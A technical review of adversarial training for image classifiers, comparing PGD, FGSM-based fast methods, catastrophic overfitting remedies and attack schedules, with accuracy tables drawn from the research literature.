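Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They used an ordinary residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The PGD column gives accuracy under a 20-step test attack.

| Training | Network | Unchanged images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard width | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
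| FGSM | Standard width | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard width | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Only PGD training made networks usefully robust to PGD, although the FGSM-trained networks scored highly against FGSM. The wide PGD-trained network reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, the headline figure from Mądry and colleagues, and their MNIST network reached 89%. Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered the wide network's accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images by about 8 points.

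The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Most pixels in these images are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1), and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3. Rounding every pixel at a threshold of 0.5 undoes most such changes. The network had learned something similar. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each amounted to a threshold on single pixels. Tramèr and colleagues got similar robustness without any adversarial training, by rounding the inputs of an ordinary network to black or white. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, so the 46% is a better measure of what PGD training can do.

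### Why the size of the network matters

A robust classifier has to classify every point in a region around each input correctly, which can require a more complicated boundary between the classes. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (4, 4) belong to class A and (3, 1) belongs to class B. A straight line can separate them. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1 can move the class A points to (1, −1) and (5, 3), and (3, 1) lies halfway between these. Any straight boundary that keeps both moved points in class A also puts (3, 1) in class A. The regions the attacker can reach from the three original points don't overlap, so a curved boundary could still separate them.

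A network too small for the more complicated boundary may learn nothing. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

Model size may also help explain an earlier failure. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the Inception v3 network whose masked gradients Tramèr and colleagues later exposed. Its accuracy at ε = 16 was 73.9% against the one-step attack used in training and 1.5% against the many-step version. They also tried training on many-step examples but gained no robustness and lost accuracy on unchanged images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. But their experiment differed from Mądry and colleagues' in other ways. The images were larger and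 came from many more classes, the attack had no random start, and half of each batch was unchanged images. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

Making the network larger also has limited benefits. In the CIFAR-10 table, widening the PGD-trained network added 7.9 points of accuracy on unchanged images but only 2.1 points under PGD. The wider network fit the attacked training images closely. Its average loss on them was 0.0218, compared with 1.11 for the narrower network, and a loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class. Yet it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Its main remaining problem was that its robustness didn't carry over to new images, and more width alone would probably not have solved this.

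*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how much robustness on CIFAR-10 could improve with more resources. A larger computing budget raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by 3 points, but the fitted trend levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. The errors that remain at that point come from the threat model, which allows changes that alter the correct answer.

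### How the trained networks fared under stronger attacks

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than the original papers had reported. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network dropped by only 3 points, to 44.04%, and their MNIST network by about 1 point, to 88.50%. Croce and Hein also found that the most robust defences they compared were variations on PGD training. PGD probably became the standard training attack mainly because models trained against it held up under such tests.

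The same tests give mixed support to the conjecture about first-order attacks. APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, also uses only gradients, but on the networks of Mądry and colleagues it reached higher losses than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes, even when PGD had 1,000 steps. PGD's loss had levelled off too early, so a plateau doesn't prove that an attack has found the highest loss it could reach. But the effect on accuracy was small. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most consistently strong version of PGD.

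On MNIST, the strongest single attack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced it to 90.57%. On CIFAR-10, the best gradient-based attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 53.10% under Square Attack. The conjecture therefore seems to be a good approximation for the CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients are informative, but a poorer guide to the security of the MNIST network.

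### What the extra steps cost

One step of ordinary training needs a forward pass to calculate the loss and a backward pass to calculate the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass to calculate the gradient for the input. Training with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, which is 8 times for the CIFAR-10 setting and 41 times for the MNIST setting. If a developer also used 20 starts per image on CIFAR-10, the factor would be 141.

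*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that a wide CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, with seven-step PGD. Most research groups could not run PGD training on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) ran it there with 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor. According to Shafahi and colleagues, its baseline model classified only 3.1% of images correctly at ε = 16 under targeted attacks, which aim for particular wrong classes. A later project used 30 attack steps and 128 processors, and reached 35.8% against targeted attacks.

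### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the cost by making each backward pass do two jobs. A backward pass works through the network from the output towards the input and calculates the gradient for the weights along the way. If it continues to the input, it also gives the gradient that an attacker needs, at little extra cost. Their "free" method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
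2. Run one forward and one backward pass, to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with one gradient. Move δ by ε in the direction given by the signs of the other, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

To keep the total computation the same, the developer divides the number of passes over the data by $m$. With $m = 8$, the network makes an eighth as many passes over the data but trains on each batch eight times in a row.

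This makes the attack cruder than PGD. The weights change after every attack step, so the attack never takes several steps against the same model. Each step is also as large as the whole budget, and δ starts at zero, so each coordinate of δ can only be −ε, 0 or ε. The δ carried over to a new batch was made for different images, so it is little more than an arbitrary starting point.

The method still did well on CIFAR-10:

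| Training | Unchanged images | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

In a 20-step test, free training with $m = 8$ seems to match PGD training in about a seventh of the time. But under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 41.47% robust accuracy for a free-trained network and 44.04% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so free training did give up some robustness.

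The first ImageNet results already showed that free training gave lower accuracy than training against two-step PGD. At ε = 4, a ResNet-50 with free training correctly classified 60.2% of unchanged images and 31.8% of images attacked with 100-step PGD. Training against two-step PGD raised these figures to 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 10,435 minutes instead of 3,016. A developer could use the time saved by free training to train a larger network. A ResNet-152 with free training reached 64.4% and 36.0%, and took about 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50 with free training, which is still less than two-step PGD took. However, the larger network needs more computation every time someone uses it.

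"Free" adversarial training is also slower than ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that it needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, while well-tuned ordinary training took minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. Researchers still use the free method to save computation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, used it instead of many-step PGD.

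### PGD in 2025 and 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes PGD as a canonical way to solve the inner maximisation. Researchers who propose a new network component or loss function often train against PGD so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used ten PGD steps of size ε/4. Their baseline, a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training, scored 44.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 2017 network's score. Researchers looking for training attacks that need less computation try to match PGD's results. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, treat two-step and ten-step PGD training as upper bounds for one-step methods.

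PGD is now somewhat less trusted as a test attack. When Gonçalves and colleagues added their new component to the baseline, robust accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3 points under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have made the improvement look three times as large. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) therefore uses PGD as an extra check beside AutoAttack. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with no adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, and examples transferred from another network reduced it to 70.59%. Since the transferred attack was stronger than the attacks with full access to the network, the true robustness is probably lower than 76.63%.

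Some researchers want to replace PGD training because it takes a lot of computation and gives no formal guarantee. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) used random noise to train a network not to magnify small changes in its input. This takes much less computation, but their best model kept only about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.2. Mądry and colleagues' network had scored 89% at the larger ε of 0.3.

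PGD is also used beyond image classifiers. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) used it to train detectors of malicious software. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) used a "persistent" version while training a method for analysing what a language model's parameters do. This version takes three attack steps per batch and carries the result over to the next batch, much as free training does. Because such an attack could get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, making its loss meaningless, the researchers evaluated with an attack that started afresh on every batch and took more steps.

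## Can a cheap one-step attack train a robust model?

FGSM needs only one extra gradient per batch, but the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with it had no robustness to PGD. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that training against a single step of PGD from a random start could change this.

The experiments compared training attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. To speed up training, all the runs below used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

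| Training attack | Unchanged images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
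| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The best one-step run matched the 2017 PGD network. PGD with the same speed-ups was still 4.6 points ahead, but it took more than five times as long. The difference in time was smaller for reaching 45% robust accuracy, which took FGSM 6.3 minutes and PGD 17.5.

Since FGSM training can mask gradients, Wong and colleagues also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which doesn't rely on gradients. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of the FGSM network's answers robust and 96.7% of the PGD network's. So one-step training can produce real robustness, at least on an easy dataset with small perturbations.

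### The collapse

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden loss of robustness to many-step attacks while accuracy on the one-step training attack rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd *epoch*, or pass over the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good training attack until then.

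*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the same event in finer detail. The drop took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. In one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, so that attack was useless for detecting it.

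### Is it the fixed size of the change?

Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapse because the attack's pixel changes vary too little in size. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. A random start with a step of 16 has the same problem, because the step takes any pixel that starts between −8 and 8 to the limit or beyond, and clipping leaves it at exactly −8 or 8. With a step of 10, about 37% of pixels end up short of the limit. PGD attacks on a collapsed network changed more pixels by intermediate amounts than attacks on a robust network did, which fits this explanation.

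Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by changing PGD training so that every pixel's perturbation also ended at −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, whereas it should have collapsed if variety were essential. They then removed the randomness from FGSM and shortened its step from 8 to 7. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start with a step of 10.

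Their explanation is that the random start helps by making the overall change smaller. For a random start and a step α of at most 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 8, a step of 10 gives a change of about 7.1, and a step of 16 gives the full 8. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and this approximation is usually more accurate for smaller changes.

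### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst input exactly when the gradient is the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a model is to this condition using *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the budget around it. In the run described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and robustness fell at the same time.

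The researchers reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. A little random noise then switched many units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. This is good evidence that a loss of local linearity can break FGSM, although the researchers couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

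Adding noise to training images also seems to make a network more locally linear. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared four ways of altering the images and found that only added noise had this effect.

Local linearity explains why the attack fails, but not why training moves towards such a network. Pan proposes that the move barely changes the training loss. Pan evaluated networks along the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights over recent training. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

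The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change suggests. Pan trained with *label smoothing*, which lowers the target probability of the correct class to about 60% and spreads the rest over the other classes. With ten classes, the loss is then about 1.5 for a perfect fit and 2.3 for a uniform guess, so a 7.5% change is almost a fifth of that range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%, which also suggests that training eventually rewards the collapsed state.

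### Which features does the network use?

Other researchers look at what a collapsed network relies on in its input. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and finds that the network almost completely stops using them after the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. On this view, the pattern that FGSM adds becomes the trigger.

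The backdoor account fits label leaking, where FGSM's pattern reveals the correct label. It also fits the loss of local linearity, because a strong response to one particular pattern can make the gradient change sharply. The disappearance of shared features is weaker evidence about the cause, because it could result from the collapse.

### Early stopping and added noise

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy against this attack suddenly dropped. This raised the robust accuracy of training with FGSM started from the original image from 0.00% to 38.86%. But training ended too early for the network to become very accurate, and it classified only 71.14% of unchanged images correctly.

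A random start keeps FGSM training from failing, but only at small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest ε at which FGSM works from 6 to 9. At ε = 10, robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was already 0% at ε = 8. In one ImageNet comparison at ε = 6, adding the random start lowered robust accuracy from 20.6% to 0.1%.

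*N-FGSM*, a 2022 method, uses more noise. As De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe it, the algorithm typically works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −2ε and 2ε to each pixel.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Train on the result without clipping it to the budget.

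With N-FGSM, a training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε, three times what the threat model allows. N-FGSM takes no more compute than FGSM with an ordinary random start and works at larger perturbation budgets, but it also fails when the budget is large enough. When De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.76% at ε = 8, 7.13% at ε = 16 and 0.23% at ε = 24. The result at ε = 16 varied widely between runs. On SVHN, N-FGSM didn't collapse at any budget they tried, up to ε = 12.

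FGSM-CKPT, a 2021 method, tries several step sizes along the attack's direction, so the network doesn't always train on changes of the same size. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that this method reached 90.02% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, but only 37.22% under AutoAttack. Weaker training attacks help keep ordinary accuracy high, but they make the network considerably less robust.

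### The GradAlign penalty

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead train the network to stay locally linear. Their *GradAlign* method adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how a gradient changes with the weights. This takes a second round of backpropagation and makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

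The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. None of the runs used early stopping.

| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

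GradAlign prevented the collapse at ε = 16, and in other tests at ε = 24 and 32. It also helped two-step PGD, which can collapse too, but brought no benefit at ε = 8, where two-step PGD was already stable. Even with GradAlign, FGSM didn't match PGD. On SVHN at ε = 8, FGSM with GradAlign reached 42.08%, ten points below ten-step PGD.

The extra computation can cancel the speed advantage of a one-step attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that GradAlign took 35,944 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, while many-step PGD took about 28,600.

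### Penalties on changes in the output

Another kind of penalty takes less compute because it compares the network's outputs, which doesn't require the gradient of a gradient. *NuAT* computes the difference between the class scores for each clean image and its attacked version, puts the differences for a batch in a matrix, and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, a measure of its overall size. *FGSM-PGI* starts each attack from a perturbation saved from earlier epochs, and penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack step. *LIET* is designed to remove information about the correct label during training.

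Pan and Yao compared these and other methods using the same networks, data and training schedule, at ε = 8. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 |
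| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |

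The one-step methods used a running average of the weights, so the fair comparison is PGD with averaged weights. Most of them would look better than many-step training if they were compared with plain PGD, but much of their lead would come from the averaging.

NuAT did best of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but worst on the two harder datasets, so a developer can't choose one of these methods from CIFAR-10 results alone. LIET and FGSM-PGI were more consistent, but FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, about four times as much as LIET.

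### Losses from certified training

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* uses an upper bound instead, so when the bound is low, the worst-case loss must be low too.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) gives such a bound with the least computation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, calculates the resulting range for every unit in the next layer, and continues to the output. It then computes the loss for the worst combination of outputs in those ranges. The bound can be very loose. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between −ε and ε, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP treats the units as independent and gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Such errors build up over many layers.

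De Palma and colleagues combined this bound with one-step attacks. Their *Exp-IBP* loss is $L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$, where α here sets the weight of the bound. They also proposed *ForwAbs*, which penalises a rough estimate of the width of the output ranges. To compute it, ForwAbs replaces every weight with its absolute value and passes the widths of the input ranges through the network once, ignoring the activation functions. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −3, 1), the estimate is 12ε, twice the most an attacker can lower the margin.

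Both methods kept FGSM training from collapsing on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and ε = 24. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a seven-layer network trained on a long schedule. IBP alone uses no attack during training.

| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |
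| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |

IBP alone beat ten-step PGD at ε = 24, but neither network is very useful at that budget. On balanced test data with ten classes, a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 24, ten-step PGD scored 6.15%, ForwAbs 4.31% and IBP 3.78%. The penalties also have to be tuned for the budget. When De Palma and colleagues tuned them for ε = 24 on a deeper network and reused the settings at ε = 12, robustness was much lower than with N-FGSM.

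### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee keep the one-step attack and change only the loss used to update the weights. Let $z$ be the network's class scores for the clean image and $z'$ its scores for the attacked image. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature is never more than 1/2, so

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z'-z)^{\top}\nabla L(z) + \tfrac14\lVert z'-z\rVert^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side, the *quadratic upper bound* (QUB). For example, suppose a two-class network gives the clean image scores of (2, 0), with the first class correct, and the attack changes them to (1, 1). The three terms are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.50, which add up to 0.87, while the actual loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The bound therefore penalises changes in the scores, especially large ones, more heavily than the ordinary loss does.

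Unlike IBP, QUB covers only the input the attack found. Its benefit seems to come from flattening the loss around each image, and You and Lee measured lower curvature in networks trained with it.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, QUB raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% and increased training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. Adding QUB to GradAlign raised robust accuracy from 45.75% to 47.33% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about three points. With an ordinary random start, QUB lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%. Switching gradually from QUB to the ordinary loss usually preserved more accuracy on unchanged images but gave a smaller gain in robustness.

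These gains are uncertain. In a separate comparison of budgets, You and Lee report 48.98% for N-FGSM without QUB at ε = 8. That is almost four points above their main result, a difference larger than the gain from QUB. At ε = 16, they report 34.97% for N-FGSM and 24.48% for PGD, but De Palma and colleagues found PGD far ahead at that budget on a different network. You and Lee also found that QUB helped less as the budget grew.

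### How much of the gap remains

In November 2026, Pan combined two output penalties with a way to undo a collapse. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 50.49% for PGD with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.15% and 26.90%. Training took about half as long as with PGD.

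The average accuracy is better established than the protection against collapse. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four did with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of those four. Pan calculates that with four successes, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed a reset by one epoch. By then the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting didn't save plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights drifted too.

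At ε = 8, the best one-step methods nearly match many-step training on these small-image datasets, in roughly 40–50% of the training time. The gap may widen again if many-step training gets the same improvements. In You and Lee's main comparison, QUB also raised ten-step PGD from 48.33% to 49.91%, higher than every one-step method they tested.

At larger budgets, the evidence still favours many-step training. GradAlign was more than four points behind ten-step PGD at ε = 16, and losses from certified training beat PGD only in some CIFAR-10 settings. Pan and Yao tested only ε = 8, so the close results for LIET and NuAT don't show that either would avoid a collapse at ε = 16. A developer who uses a one-step attack at these larger budgets should check every epoch with at least ten-step PGD and keep earlier checkpoints.

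## Is the strongest available attack always the best one to train on?

The strongest available attack is not always the best one to train on. Adding steps to a PGD attack makes the trained network more robust at first, but on CIFAR-10 steps beyond about the tenth add little. Some networks also do better when the attack is weak early in training, or when it stops soon after it succeeds. The largest recent gains in robustness came from extra training images, with almost no change to the attack.

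### More attack steps

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared networks trained with 1 to 16 attack steps. The last column assumes that training with $K$ steps takes $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

| Change in attack steps | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain per added step | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
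| 4 to 8 | 2.59 points | 0.65 | 80% |
| 8 to 10 | 0.75 points | 0.38 | 22% |
| 10 to 16 | 0.51 points | 0.09 | 55% |

The first few steps matter most because they prevent gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far a network's loss departs from a linear approximation within the perturbation budget. The departure was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. When the loss is nearly linear, a short attack already gets close to the worst input, so adding steps gains little.

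*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports little or no gain from increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 40, with each step of size ε/6. Twelve steps of that size can cross the allowed range. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, networks trained with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 were the most robust, and larger and smaller steps both did worse.

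Random restarts probably add little during training too, since PGD usually reaches similar losses from different starting points.

### Weaker attacks early in training

*Curriculum training* presents easy examples first and harder ones later. A 2018 version for adversarial training gradually increased the number of PGD steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues objected that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength, because an attack can overshoot a peak in the loss. They proposed measuring how close the attack is to a peak:

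$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in S}\ (\delta'-\delta)\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

This quantity, the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC), estimates how much further the loss could rise if the gradient stayed the same. In the earlier example, the loss is $3+\delta-2\delta^2$ and δ can range from −1 to 1. FGSM ends at δ = 1, where the slope is −3. Moving to δ = −1 would raise the loss by an estimated 6, so the FOSC is 6. At the true maximum, δ = 0.25, the slope and the FOSC are zero. The FOSC is also zero at a lower peak, so it can reveal a failed attack but can't prove that an attack found the worst input.

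Wang, Ma and colleagues found that PGD reached low FOSC values most easily at the start of training. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks then, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust. Training on FGSM alone would have risked a collapse, but they used PGD for the remaining 100 epochs.

Their full method, *dynamic adversarial training*, sets a FOSC target that falls steadily to zero over most of the training run. PGD stops working on an image once it meets the current target. Early attacks therefore stop sooner, and later ones come closer to a peak.

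### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use the network's mistakes to determine when to stop the attack. PGD normally keeps raising the loss after the network has given a wrong answer, which can push images of one class so far into another that the network has difficulty separating the two. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, 20-step PGD thoroughly mixed the classes' representations in a late layer, while an attack that stopped at the first mistake mixed them much less.

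*Friendly adversarial training* works as follows:

1. Run PGD and check the network's answer after each step.
2. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
3. If the answer never becomes wrong, use all the steps, usually ten.

Suppose the network first misclassifies an image after three steps. With τ = 1, the attack stops after four steps and skips the remaining six. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks become stronger without a schedule. Zhang and colleagues found that raising τ above 2 kept lowering accuracy on unchanged images but no longer improved robustness.

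Friendly training also allows a larger perturbation budget. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD, robust accuracy fell sharply once the training budget exceeded about ε = 15. With friendly training at τ = 3, it did not fall sharply until about ε = 23.

The table compares these methods on wide CIFAR-10 networks at a test budget of ε = 8. The margin attack takes 30 PGD steps but maximises a margin between class scores instead of cross-entropy.

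| Training | Unchanged images | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (the 2017 network) | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, training ε = 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training ε = 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the same training budget, friendly training improved accuracy on unchanged images by two points and left robustness about the same. Doubling the training budget replaced that accuracy gain with a gain in robustness. But the gains depend on the attack used for testing. Dynamic training beat the 2017 network by 2.9 points under PGD and only 0.5 under the margin attack, while curriculum training fell 4.5 points behind.

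### Adjusting the attack to the image or class

Some images are easier to attack than others, so the same attack settings may be too strong for one image and too weak for another. LAS-AT, a 2022 method, trains a second network to choose the settings. Gonçalves and colleagues describe LAS-AT as adjusting the attack's strength for each image, and another method, CFA, as adjusting it for each class.

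There is a good reason to look at classes. Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues, in *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, cite a finding that accuracy varies far more between classes after adversarial training than after ordinary training, with a variance 28 times as high. Their own method, published in 2025, rotates several attacks through the classes:

1. Divide training into phases and give each phase a set of attacks of similar strength, with stronger sets later.
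2. Within a phase, change the assignments so that every class faces every attack.
3. End the phase by giving the most damaging attacks to the most vulnerable classes.

They chose the attacks by training with and without each one. Adding a margin attack or a version of PGD with momentum improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding FGSM lowered both considerably, so a greater variety of attacks doesn't always help.

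### How the methods do under AutoAttack

Khamaiseh and colleagues also tested earlier methods on CIFAR-10, including under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

| Training | Unchanged images | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.89% | 57.78% | 51.68% | 48.32% |
| Curriculum | 89.92% | 78.55% | 40.27% | 0.14% |
| Friendly | 89.06% | 58.81% | 48.28% | 44.42% |
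| LAS-AT | 87.34% | 62.11% | 56.39% | 53.03% |
| Rotating attacks | 91.15% | 64.98% | 68.71% | 55.74% |

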